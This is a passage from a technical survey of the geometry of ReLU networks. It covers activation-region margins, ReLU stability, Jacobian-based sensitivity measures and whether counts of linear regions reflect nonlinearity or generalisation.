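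Real gates are not independent. The average is still ten flips, but the chance of no flips depends on how much the flips cluster. If all 10,000 gates always flipped together, that chance would be 0.999. Some clustering occurs in practice. In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) shrink trained networks partly by merging units whose on/off states are highly correlated across inputs.

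The stronger claim depends on the smallest margin in the network, while the weaker one depends on most of the margins. A lemma in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that few units in an untrained network have pre-activations close to zero, which supports the weaker claim. The smallest margin can still be tiny. If 10,000 margins were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, their average would be about 0.5 and the smallest about 0.0001.

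Whether a perturbation flips a gate also depends on whether it is random or aimed at that gate. Gaussian noise with standard deviation s on every pixel shifts a pre-activation by an amount with standard deviation s‖g‖₂, so a gate with Euclidean margin m flips with probability Φ(−m/s), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This formula is exact for the first layer and approximate for later ones, because earlier gates may change too. The probability is 16% when m = s and 0.1% when m = 3s. On a 784-pixel image, the noise has a total length of about 28s, and a perturbation of that length aimed at one gate could flip it if its margin is less than about 28s. With the evenly spread margins above and s = 0.001, random noise flips about four of the 10,000 gates on average, while an aimed perturbation of the same length could flip any one of about 280.

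Even slightly different photographs will therefore often fail to share a pattern exactly, though their patterns may still be very close in Hamming distance.

### Measured distances to the nearest boundary

Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that in a randomly initialised network, the distance from an input to the nearest boundary, averaged over inputs and weights, is at least a constant divided by the number of units. The constant depends on the size of the units' gradients and on how concentrated their biases are. The bound holds because the total area of the boundaries, per unit volume of input space, grows only in proportion to the number of units. The inputs within a distance ε of a boundary fill a volume of roughly ε times that area, so if ε is a small enough fraction of 1/(number of units), most inputs lie farther away.

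They then measured the distance in fully connected networks while training them on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They used 10,000 random points with the same mean and variance per pixel as the training images, and averaged over 12 runs. Throughout training, the average distance stayed roughly between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units, or between 0.002 and 0.008 for a network with three layers of 64 units. Points from the training set or the test set gave similar results.

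During training, the average distance first rose quickly and then fell more slowly. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that regions may expand while a network learns general patterns and contract while it memorises individual images, but they call this speculation. In one network with four layers of 16 units, the distances varied over many orders of magnitude, so the average leaves out a lot.

Lee and colleagues measured the margin on real test images in a larger MNIST network, with four hidden layers of 300 units. The median was 0.0006, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Based on the range Hanin and Rolnick found, we would expect 0.0003 to 0.00125 for 1,200 units. The agreement is weak evidence, because one figure is a median and the other an average, and the two groups may have scaled the pixels differently.

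Lee and colleagues also computed the L1 margin, the smallest change to any single pixel that takes the image out of its region. The median was 0.0053, or 1.35 grey levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. For half of the test images, then, changing the right pixel by at most two grey levels is enough to change the activation pattern.

No two of the 10,000 test images lay in the same linear region or had the same Jacobian, so this data set has no pairs for the identity test to compare, even though many of the images are near-identical drawings of the same digit.

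Exact measurements take more computation as inputs grow. Lee and colleagues get the gradients of all units by fixing the gates and running the frozen network on one zero input and one input for each pixel in each colour channel. This takes 785 runs for an MNIST image. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels would take about 268,000 runs, which they did not attempt. Theory and smaller experiments suggest that larger networks have smaller margins. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) found that the density of linear regions grows steadily with model size. But extrapolating the MNIST figures to a modern network with millions of units would be guesswork.

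### How many regions lie near an input

The nearest boundary may be the only one close to the input, or one of thousands. *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020) gives an upper bound on the number of regions that meet a ball around a given input. The algorithm works layer by layer, bounding how far each pre-activation can move while the input stays in the ball. If these bounds allow C pre-activations to change sign, at most 2ᶜ regions meet the ball. When C is zero, the ball lies inside one region. The true number can be far below 2ᶜ, because most combinations of gate states may be impossible and because the bounds on the pre-activations are conservative.

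They applied it to a very small task, telling the digit 0 from the digit 4 in images reduced to 6 by 6 pixels, using balls of radius 0.4. During training, the number of training images whose ball contained only one region almost always grew until the network converged, though it sometimes fell slightly just before then. So the boundaries tended to move away from the training data. Still, the balls around training images tended to contain more regions than balls around arbitrary points in input space.

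This seems to conflict with Hanin and Rolnick's finding that distances to the nearest boundary are similar at random, training and test points, but the two studies measured different things. A bound on the number of regions in a ball depends on every gate that can change within the ball, while the distance to the nearest boundary depends on only one gate. The studies also used different kinds of random points, and a 36-pixel task with two classes may not resemble full MNIST.

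Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measure the density of boundaries instead. They add a little Gaussian noise to the biases, which moves the boundaries slightly, and calculate the average amount of boundary per unit volume around each input. The result, which they call local complexity, is approximately

the sum over units of the average of ‖g‖₂ · ρ(z),

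where ρ is the density of the noise in the unit's bias, evaluated at the value that would put the unit exactly on its boundary. The sum counts a unit only when a path of active units connects it to the output. A unit contributes most when its gradient is large and its pre-activation is near zero, which are the same conditions that make its gate margin small.

Patel and Montúfar prove that local complexity limits the network's total variation over the data, meaning how much its output changes as the input moves. They offer this as a partial explanation for an earlier finding by Humayun and colleagues that the number of regions near the data drops sharply very late in training, at about the time the network becomes more robust to adversarial examples. Patel and Montúfar reproduced a similar drop. Hanin and Rolnick's MNIST runs lasted 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and ended with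 the regions contracting, so they may have been too short to show the drop. The next section covers a separate measurement, how often gates change along paths between inputs.

### Training networks to have larger margins

Since margins are small in ordinary networks, several groups have tried to enlarge them. Lee and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss. For each unit it is

‖g‖₂² + C · max(0, 1 − |z|),

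averaged over all units in their best networks. The penalty favours small gradients and pre-activations of at least 1 in size, and C sets the balance between them. The threshold of 1 is arbitrary, because rescaling a unit changes its pre-activations but not the network's function. Only the combination of the two terms enlarges the margin.

| Training on MNIST | Test accuracy | Median Euclidean margin | Largest Euclidean margin | Linear regions among 10,000 test images |
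|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0091 | 10,000 |
| With penalty, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.107 | 9,986 |
| With penalty, C = 1 | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.4345 | 8,523 |

The median margin grew about fifteenfold at the same accuracy, and about fiftyfold when accuracy fell by one percentage point. Good performance therefore doesn't require such small margins, at least on MNIST. But even a margin of 0.0297 is small, since brightening every pixel by one grey level moves an image by 0.11.

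The last column gives early evidence of how useful exact pattern equality is for classification. In the network with 9,986 regions, the few test images that shared a region always had the same label. In the network with 8,523 regions, some regions contained similar-looking digits with different labels, such as a 1 and a 7. As regions get larger, they eventually group inputs that a classifier should distinguish.

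The penalty helped much less on harder images. Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on photographs from 256 categories, after replacing its max-pooling layer with average pooling. They could not compute the margins, so they searched for the image change, of at most 8/256 per pixel, that most altered the slope of the correct class's score. The penalty lowered the median slope change found by this search by only 6%, with accuracy almost the same. In the ordinary network, the altered images rarely changed the predicted class (42 of 1,024 cases).

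Croce and colleagues add a training penalty that applies when an image is too close to the edge of its region, too close to a class boundary, or on the wrong side of a class boundary. They found that the regions in ordinary networks are too small to give a meaningful guarantee about adversarial examples. With the penalty, they could compute the exact smallest change that alters the class for up to 99% of test images, depending on the data set. The penalty pushes away several of the nearest region boundaries instead of only the closest, because many verification methods work well only when most gates keep their state for small input changes.

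### ReLU stability

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, call a ReLU stable on an input if no allowed perturbation changes its state, and unstable otherwise. If each pixel may change by at most ε, all the ReLUs are stable exactly when every allowed perturbation keeps the input in the same activation region, which is the case if the smallest per-pixel gate margin is greater than ε. The number of unstable ReLUs is more informative, because it counts the gates that at least one allowed perturbation can change.

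The number of unstable ReLUs is an upper limit on how many gates any one allowed perturbation, random or adversarial, can flip. A single perturbation may not be able to flip them all. For example, take two first-layer units with pre-activations x − 0.1 and −x − 0.1, at the input 0. If x may move by 0.2 in either direction, both units are unstable. But the first turns on only when x > 0.1 and the second only when x < −0.1, so no value of x turns both on.

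Counting the unstable ReLUs exactly is hard, so Xiao and colleagues bound each pre-activation by interval arithmetic, which carries ranges of possible values from layer to layer. If the lower and upper bounds have the same sign, the ReLU is stable. The bounds are often too wide, because simple interval arithmetic ignores that units depend on the same input. For example, when x lies between 0 and 1, the units x + 2 and −x + 2 are both on and always add up to 4, yet interval arithmetic allows any sum from 3 to 5. In Xiao and colleagues' MNIST networks, the simple method overestimated the number of unstable ReLUs in the third layer by 128.5%. A refined version, which cancels terms such as x and −x, kept the error there below 36.8%.

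Xiao and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty on unstable ReLUs, those whose bounds have opposite signs. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the strongest penalty they report in detail reduced the number of unstable ReLUs to 16% of the number without it. Exact verification became 65 times faster, and test accuracy fell by one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell further, from 50.7% to 40.5%, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. However, the share of images that the verifier could prove robust within two minutes rose from 7.1% to 20.3%. They suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs, which would mean that some of the gates that switch close to the data are useful to the classifier.

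A gate that is on for every photograph is perfectly stable, but its state contains no information about which photograph the network received. Xiao and colleagues replaced ReLUs that were on for fewer than 10% of the training images with the zero function, and those that were off for fewer than 10% with the identity. These gates had contributed to the stability of the pattern, but removing them reduced accuracy on MNIST only from 98.99% to 98.94%.

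Plate and colleagues use the same fact in networks that stand in for chemical processes within larger optimisation problems. Solvers for these problems can still handle only fairly small networks. Plate and colleagues shift the biases of units that are almost always off or almost always on until their gates stop changing, and merge units whose gates nearly always agree. On their largest problem, these changes cut solving time by 40% to 50% and gave solutions within 1% of the reference.

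## Sensitivity of the output and frequency of gate changes near data

While the input to a piecewise-linear network stays within one region, the output changes according to the slope of the effective map. When the input crosses into another region, the slope usually changes, so the output responds differently to further movement.

The output and the gates both change in the two-gate network f(x) = 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) as the input moves in a straight line from (0.7, 0.25) to (1, 0.5). For the first 9% of the segment, only the first gate is on, and the output rises from 0.9 to 0.909. Then the second gate turns on, and the output falls steadily to 0.5.

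In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) measured output sensitivity and the frequency of gate changes separately in thousands of trained image classifiers. They wanted to know which one is associated with good generalisation, meaning good performance on unseen images.

### The norm of the Jacobian

A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Novak and colleagues take the Jacobian J of the probabilities with respect to the pixels and compute its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They average this norm over test images, which requires no labels.

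The norm measures the average response to noise. Add independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance ε to every pixel. If the noise is small, probability i changes by about Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ Δxⱼ, and squaring this gives a sum of terms Jᵢⱼ Jᵢₖ Δxⱼ Δxₖ. Because the noise on different pixels is independent, the average of Δxⱼ Δxₖ is zero when j and k differ, and ε when they are the same. Only the squared entries survive, and adding them up over all the outputs gives

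E‖JΔx‖² = ε Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ² = ε‖J‖²,

where ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm. The two-gate network has no softmax, so its Jacobian at (0.7, 0.25) is just the slope (2, −2), whose squared norm is 8. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has variance 0.0001, so the expected squared change in the output is 0.0008, and a typical change is about 0.028. The nearest boundary is 3.5 standard deviations away, so the noise seldom reaches it.

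With a softmax, the activation pattern determines the slopes of the scores but not J itself. For two classes with scores f₁ and f₂, and probability p for the first class,

‖J‖ = √2 · p(1 − p) · ‖∇f₁ − ∇f₂‖₂.

The last factor is constant throughout a region, but p varies. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. So the norm can be small either because the scores respond weakly to the pixels or because the network is confident.

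### Counting transitions

For the second measure, Novak and colleagues shift an image sideways, one pixel at a time, until it is back where it started, and interpolate between successive shifts. For an MNIST digit, this gives a closed path through 28 images. They take k evenly spaced points z₀, z₁, … on the path and add up the Hamming distances H between successive activation patterns:

t(x) = Σᵢ H(A(zᵢ), A(zᵢ₊₁)), with zₖ = z₀.

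The number of transitions counts the gate changes between neighbouring sample points along a path. It misses any gate that changes and changes back between two neighbouring points, so the experiments used about a million points per path. The paths were made by shifting images of digits, because a shifted digit is still a digit and the path therefore stays close to realistic images.

One could instead add up the changes in slope along the path, which would measure how sharply the function bends. Novak and colleagues discuss this but count transitions, partly because computing so many slopes takes too long. Counting transitions gives every gate change the same weight, as the Hamming distance does.

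### Near the training data and away from it

Novak and colleagues first compared different parts of the input space for networks with 20 layers of 200 ReLUs each, trained on MNIST. They measured the sensitivity of the output and the frequency of gate changes along three kinds of ellipse, and averaged the results over 128 training runs. One ellipse passed through three training images of the same digit, another passed through three images of different digits, and the third was random and almost certainly came nowhere near a realistic image.

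The Jacobian norm stayed about the same along the random ellipses. Along the ellipses through training images, it dropped sharply near each image and rose in between, and it rose more between different digits than between examples of the same digit. The density of transitions followed the same pattern. Mixtures of two 3s look more like a real digit than mixtures of a 3 and a 7, so both measures seem to rise as the input moves away from realistic images. Novak and colleagues warn that this interpretation may not hold for more complex images, where a mixture of two pictures from one class need not resemble anything.

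The drop in the Jacobian norm is hard to interpret. These networks classify every training image correctly and are probably very confident about most of them, and confidence alone would shrink the softmax Jacobian at those images. The drop in transitions is better evidence that the training images lie in unusual places, because the transition count doesn't involve the softmax.

*Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (Özkan and Hirsch, 2026) counted gate changes along straight segments between held-out examples from the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, a medical data set with two classes. Training reduced the number of changes between examples of the same class and increased it between examples of different classes.

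The arrangement of the boundaries also depends on how long the network trains. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tracked the density of boundaries around data points throughout training. They placed 50 points at a small distance around an image, in opposite pairs along 25 random perpendicular directions, and counted the units whose pre-activations differed in sign among those points. In most of their networks, the density fell, then rose until the network fitted its training data, then fell again. During the rise, boundaries could be denser around training images than around test images. During the final fall, the boundaries moved away from the data and gathered around the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

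The gain in robustness that comes with this late drop can be slow. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on adversarial examples began to rise after about 10,000 training steps and nearly matched ordinary test accuracy after 200,000. The pattern was similar in convolutional networks and in a small GPT-style language model. However, the language model's smooth units have no real gates, so for them the method only counts sign changes.

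Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's pre-activations during training, weakened or removed the effect. Humayun and colleagues show that batch normalisation pulls boundaries towards the training data. In a ResNet-18 trained with it on the full ImageNet dataset, the density of boundaries near the data kept rising. Since ResNets normally include batch normalisation, boundaries in an ordinary image classifier may not avoid the data.

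Patel and Montúfar's bound on total variation gives one reason why the density of boundaries and the slope would fall together. But the bound also depends on the greatest rate at which the later layers can amplify a change, which can grow during training. The density of boundaries can therefore fall without a corresponding fall in the slope.

### Comparing different networks

Novak and colleagues then asked whether networks that generalise better are less sensitive. They started with pairs of networks that shared every setting except one:

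- true or random training labels;
- with or without data augmentation (random shifts and flips of the training images);
- ReLUs or hard sigmoids, which are flat outside a short sloping section;
- small random batches of training images or the whole training set at every step.

Except in the augmentation pairs, both networks in a pair had to classify every training image correctly. In each of the four comparisons, the option that generalised better also had the lower Jacobian norm. It also had fewer transitions, except in the comparison between small batches and the whole training set. The result for ReLUs surprised the researchers because a hard sigmoid's output is confined to the range from 0 to 1, which one might expect to make a network less sensitive.

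The largest experiment covered 335,671 fully connected networks with randomly chosen settings, trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Widths ranged from 1 to 65,536 units and depths from 2 to 65 layers, with five kinds of unit and five optimisers. Among the 2,160 networks that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, a lower Jacobian norm went with a smaller generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. The number of transitions showed no general relation to the gap. The results were the same for 2,097 networks that reached at least 99.9% training accuracy on CIFAR-100.

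Novak and colleagues say the transition count fails because it depends strongly on the number of units. For example, if each unit of the two-gate network is replaced with ten identical copies, each with a tenth of the original outgoing weight, the function and its Jacobian stay the same, but the number of transitions on a small circle around (0.5, 0.5) rises from four to 40. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the network that generalised best also had the most parameters, about 10,000 times as many as the smallest network that could fit the data. Choosing networks with fewer transitions would tend to exclude such networks.

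Özkan and Hirsch calculate this dependence on size for networks with random weights. If the input is a single number, a first-layer unit with weight w and bias b switches on or off where the input equals −b/w. When w and b are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and equal variance, this point falls between −1 and 1 with probability one half, so a layer of 100 such units averages 50 gate changes on that interval and a layer of 1,000 averages 500. For deeper networks, they prove that the expected number of gate changes grows in proportion to the number of units if the depth and relative widths of the layers stay fixed. The formula also predicted the counts in their untrained networks on the cancer data.

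They also prove that, in wide random networks, very few gate changes leave the output's slope unchanged. A change can have no effect on the slope only if some later layer is completely off, and a layer of 20 units is off at a given input with a probability of about one in a million. The transition count fails because it ignores the size of these effects, each of which can be small in a large network.

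Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, provide a test of whether the count becomes useful when only networks of the same size are compared. They trained the same encoder (the part of the network that turns an image into a list of features) with several methods, and counted the activation regions on a plane through three images of different classes. Some methods used labels, while the self-supervised ones learned without them, for example by making the features of two altered versions of one image similar.

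| Training method, MNIST | Uses labels | Accuracy | Regions on the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | yes | 88.0% | 12,817 |
| Triplet loss | yes | 85.3% | 7,365 |
| SimCLR | no | 83.5% | 4,297 |
| SimSiam | no | 79.2% | 3,653 |
| MoCo | no | 66.4% | 8,731 |

The most accurate network had the most regions, but the MoCo network had twice as many as the SimCLR network and was much less accurate. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, the ordinary classifier had 78,178 regions and the triplet network 41,413, although the triplet network was two percentage points more accurate. Across training methods, these counts don't support Muthivhi and van Zyl's conclusion that such measurements can be reliable indicators of performance, though a count may still be useful for following one network through training. Most of the plane also consists of mixtures of images,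 on which a classifier's accuracy isn't measured.

We can learn little about how well a network generalises from how often its activation pattern changes, unless we are comparing very similar networks. The slopes that the patterns select are more informative.

### Single images

Novak and colleagues also tested whether the Jacobian norm can identify the individual images a network misclassifies. They compared the norm with the loss on 1,000 test images, for five randomly chosen networks on each of four data sets. Most images with the highest norms were misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude lower than those of correctly classified ones.

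The two-class formula explains both findings. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where the network is least confident, and predictions made with low confidence are often wrong. The factor is equally small at p = 0.99 and p = 0.01, so it does not distinguish confident mistakes from confident correct answers. For more classes, Novak and colleagues derive approximate bounds in which the norm for the correct class is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of that class. Their measurements fit these bounds well.

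The bounds rely on the assumption that the slopes of the scores have roughly the same size for every class and input. If so, the norm depends almost entirely on the probabilities, which the network already outputs. The result for single images is therefore weak evidence that the slope selected by an image's pattern contains any information about that image beyond the network's confidence.

### Before or after the softmax

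The activation pattern selects the slopes of the raw scores, before the softmax, and findings conflict on how well these slopes predict generalisation. Novak and colleagues mention that the Jacobian norm was less predictive in their experiments when computed without the softmax. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, found the opposite in convolutional networks. They measured how closely each version correlated with test loss for two VGG and two ResNet architectures on CIFAR-10.

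| Measure | Correlation with test loss |
|---|---|
| Jacobian norm, after softmax | 0.116 |
| Jacobian norm, before softmax | 0.414 |
| Response to random noise, after softmax | 0.381 |
| Response to random noise, before softmax | 0.648 |

They attribute this to confident mistakes, which make the softmax Jacobian small where the loss is large. Novak and colleagues also predicted the gap in accuracy, which counts mistakes, while Forouzesh and colleagues predicted the loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Shrinking all of a network's scores by the same factor leaves every predicted class unchanged, but it lowers the measured sensitivity and can also lower the loss. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect the size of the scores rather than how often the network is right.

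Their best measure adds Gaussian noise to the image and computes the variance of the change in the average score over all classes. The noise has a definite size, so it can push an image across boundaries, and the measure then combines both kinds of response. The average score is a slightly odd choice, since raising every score by the same amount changes the average but none of the probabilities. Computing this measure took less than a tenth of the time needed for the Jacobian.

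Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, offer stronger evidence for the slopes themselves. They trained convolutional networks and ResNets of many widths, with up to 20% of the training labels randomly changed. As width increases in this setting, test error rises to a peak at about the size where the network can just fit all its training data, then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. For each network, they calculated the largest factor by which the slope of the scores can magnify an input change at each training image, and averaged the results. This average rose and fell with the test error, as did the same measure on test images and on random noise.

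The same happened in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. These networks aren't piecewise linear, so they have no exact activation patterns, but they do have a Jacobian.

However, the gates may contribute little to this result. A gate matrix D has only zeros and ones on its diagonal, so it can't magnify anything, and the slope at any input is at most the product of the weight matrices' magnifying factors. This limit depends only on the weights. Gamba and colleagues calculated it for their convolutional networks and ResNets and found that it also followed the test error closely. Networks of different widths can therefore differ in sensitivity mainly because their weights differ. Within a single network, the weights are the same for every input, so any difference between the slopes at two inputs must come from the gates.

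*Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022) turns the same idea into a measure called geometric complexity, the average squared Frobenius norm of the score Jacobian over a data set. In a ReLU network, this is the sum of the linear regions' squared slopes, each weighted by the share of the data in that region, so regions without data don't count. *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity* (2024) uses the measure in an upper bound on a classifier's error on new data.

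Changing the slope directly is a better test than correlation. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) adds a training penalty on the steepest slope of any single class score. It improved test performance and adversarial robustness in a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. *GrokAlign* (2025) also controls the size of the Jacobian during training, mostly in piecewise-linear networks. This made networks more robust and could speed up or prevent grokking, in which a network suddenly improves on test data long after fitting its training data.

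The Frobenius norm doesn't distinguish a strong response in one direction from weaker responses in many. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) therefore measures how evenly large image encoders spread their sensitivity across input directions. Barlow Twins, a self-supervised encoder, was about equally sensitive in many directions, while CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE concentrated their sensitivity in a few.

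### When low sensitivity is a disadvantage

Novak and colleagues studied only image classification, where a small change to the pixels rarely changes the right answer. They caution against extending their results to tasks such as weather forecasting, where a small change to the input might change the right answer.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) studies transformers that read strings of zeros and ones, using a different notion of sensitivity that involves neither slopes nor gates. A function's sensitivity at a string is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. For parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd, flipping any bit changes the output. The paper proves that, for long inputs, transformers can fit highly sensitive functions only at sharp minima of the loss, where small changes to the weights ruin the fit. It also notes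 that a preference for insensitive functions does not necessarily help on real tasks.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, on sufficiently long inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has some string where flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. In its experiments, this bias persisted after training. The simple function that returns the first bit has no such string, since flipping that bit always changes the answer. The theory therefore predicts that transformers effectively cannot learn this function for long inputs.

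## Whether more linear regions mean a more nonlinear function

A piecewise-linear network can have a huge number of linear regions and still compute a nearly linear function if neighbouring activation patterns select nearly the same affine map. Researchers long treated the number of regions as a measure of how complex a network's function is, because closely approximating a complicated curve takes many linear pieces. The measure works only if each additional region makes the function more nonlinear.

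### The largest possible number

*On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) used the count to compare deep networks with shallow ones that have the same number of units. For a single hidden layer, geometers already knew the answer. Each gate switches along a hyperplane, and n hyperplanes divide a space of n₀ dimensions into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, n₀)

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. For the two-gate network this is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

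Several layers allow far more regions, because each layer can fold the space on which the next one works. Take one input between 0 and 1 and two ReLUs:

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5).

The output of t rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 0.5 to 1. The inputs 0.2 and 0.8 both give 0.4, so the next layer treats them identically. If that layer computes t again, the graph has two peaks and four straight pieces. Ten such layers, with 20 units in total, produce 1,024 pieces. A single hidden layer of 20 units can produce at most 21 pieces and would need at least 1,023 units to match the deep network.

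*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* extends the folding trick to any number of inputs. Suppose a network has L layers of n units each, and n is a multiple of n₀. Every layer except the last can use n/n₀ units per coordinate to fold that coordinate into n/n₀ strips. This stacks (n/n₀)^n₀ cells on top of one another, and the last layer cuts through the whole stack as a shallow network would. The maximum is therefore at least

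(n/n₀)^((L−1)n₀) · [C(n, 0) + … + C(n, n₀)],

which grows exponentially with L. The weights that achieve such a count are not isolated points. Every region has some volume, so a small enough change to the weights leaves at least as many regions as before. But the chance of drawing such weights at random may be very small.

### The usual number

Hanin and Rolnick asked how many regions a network has on average. They prove that if the N units outnumber the n₀ inputs, the average number of activation regions per unit of volume, in any cube above a certain size, is at most

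(T · N)^n₀ / n₀!.

The constant T depends on how steep the units' responses are and how tightly their biases cluster. Depth does not appear in the formula, so it can matter only through T.

With one input, a region ends wherever some unit's pre-activation crosses zero. A unit switches many times only if its pre-activation crosses zero many times, which requires either steep slopes or slopes and biases that fit together precisely. The folding network has both. Its slope doubles with every layer and reaches 1,024 by the tenth, and if the second layer's threshold were 1.2 instead of 0.5, that gate would never switch. Ordinary random weights meet neither condition, and Hanin and Rolnick think gradient descent has difficulty learning them.

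Even in a small network, the upper limit on the number of linear regions is far higher than the usual number. The table gives both numbers for a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 units. Plate and colleagues quote the formula for the upper limit from a 2017 paper by Montúfar.

| Quantity | Regions |
|---|---|
| All conceivable patterns, 2⁹⁶ | about 8 × 10²⁸ |
| Upper limit on the maximum | 148,035,889 |
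| Number that folding can reach | 34,668,544 |
| Maximum for one layer of 96 units | 4,657 |
| Usual number for random weights, 96²/2 | 4,608 |

With random weights, the three-layer network has about as many regions as a single layer with the same number of units. Vincent and Schwager's twenty-unit network had 166 regions, which is also close to its usual value of 20²/2 = 200.

Training might still increase the count, so Hanin and Rolnick gave networks tasks on which extra regions should help. They trained the three-layer network for 2,000 epochs to memorise random points in the plane with random labels. The count rose as the network had more to memorise, but only by a small constant factor, and the network essentially failed to learn the hardest version of the task. On MNIST with partly random labels, a line through the input space crossed roughly 96 regions, about one per unit. It crossed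 slightly more when more of the labels were random.

The theorem hardly restricts the MNIST networks, because they have more inputs (784 pixels) than units (96), and in that case the bound becomes 2ᴺ per unit of volume. The evidence for image classifiers comes from counts of linear regions along lines and planes. These counts suggest that an ordinary deep network bends about as often as a shallow one of the same size, but they don't measure how sharply it bends.

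### Finding every boundary on a line

*Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba et al., 2022) tests whether the number of linear regions reflects how nonlinear a trained network is. The test requires an accurate count in networks of realistic design. Novak and colleagues had compared activation patterns at closely spaced sample points, which can miss small regions.

The KTH method jumps from one boundary to the next. It starts at an input and a direction, and carries both through the network with the gates fixed at their current states. At each unit this gives the pre-activation z and the rate r at which z changes along the direction. The gate would switch after a step of

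λ = −z / r.

The algorithm discards negative steps, which lead backwards, and takes the smallest remaining step over all units. This brings it to the next boundary, where it updates the gates. It repeats this until the activation pattern matches that of the end point. Activation regions are convex, so a straight line never enters the same one twice.

In the two-gate network, consider the segment from (0.7, 0.25) to (1, 0.5), whose direction is (0.3, 0.25). The first gate has z = 0.45 and r = 0.05, so λ = −9 and the gate's boundary lies behind the starting point. The second gate has z = −0.05 and r = 0.55, so λ = 0.09. The algorithm moves 9% of the way along the segment and turns on the second gate. The pattern then matches the one at the end of the segment.

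The algorithm ignores steps below one millionth to avoid getting stuck at a boundary because of rounding errors. About 2% of the regions it found were no larger than this. ExactLine, an earlier algorithm by Sotoudeh and Thakur, also divides a line exactly into affine pieces. It can handle max pooling, which the KTH researchers avoided by using average pooling.

### Absolute deviation

To measure nonlinearity, the KTH researchers compare the network's output f along a segment with the straight line a between the outputs at the segment's two ends. The absolute deviation is the area between the two graphs, ∫ |f − a|. For a classifier, they calculate this area for each class score and take the square root of the sum of the squared areas.

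On the segment above, the output at the boundary is 0.909, while the straight line from 0.9 to 0.5 is at 0.864 there, so the largest gap is 0.045. The region between the two graphs is a triangle, and the segment is 0.39 long, so the deviation is ½ × 0.045 × 0.39, or about 0.009.

The following functions all start and end at zero on a path of length 1.

| Function | Regions crossed | Absolute deviation |
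|---|---|---|
| Constant zero | 1 | 0 |
| One tooth of height 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 512 teeth of height 0.001 | 1,024 | 0.0005 |
| 512 teeth of height 1 | 1,024 | 0.5 |

Counting regions can overstate nonlinearity, since the small teeth produce 1,024 regions although the function is almost flat. Absolute deviation measures how far the function is from a straight line but not how often it turns, so it is the same for one large tooth as for 512.

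Absolute deviation also shares a weakness with the norm of the score Jacobian, because scaling up all the scores increases both without changing any predicted class. The KTH researchers present absolute deviation as a check on region counts rather than as a new predictor of generalisation.

### Regions and deviation in trained classifiers

They measured both quantities on 1,024 closed paths through CIFAR images. For each path, they shifted a training image to eight positions around a circle with a radius of four pixels, then connected the shifted versions into a loop with straight segments. The networks were VGG8, a plain convolutional network with about 174,000 parameters, and a narrow ResNet18 with about 700,000. A typical loop crossed around 80,000 regions in VGG8 and about four times as many in ResNet18, so even two versions of one photograph shifted a few pixels apart had thousands of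 boundaries between them.

If every region contributed about equally to the nonlinearity, the loops that cross the most regions would also have the largest deviations. The researchers tested this with rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures order the loops identically and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On CIFAR-10, the correlations ranged from −0.15, for VGG8 with ordinary training, to 0.27, for ResNet18 with completely random labels. On CIFAR-100, VGG8 had a correlation of 0.00 with ordinary training and 0.11 with data augmentation. The number of regions a loop crosses is therefore a poor predictor of how far the output departs from straight lines along it.

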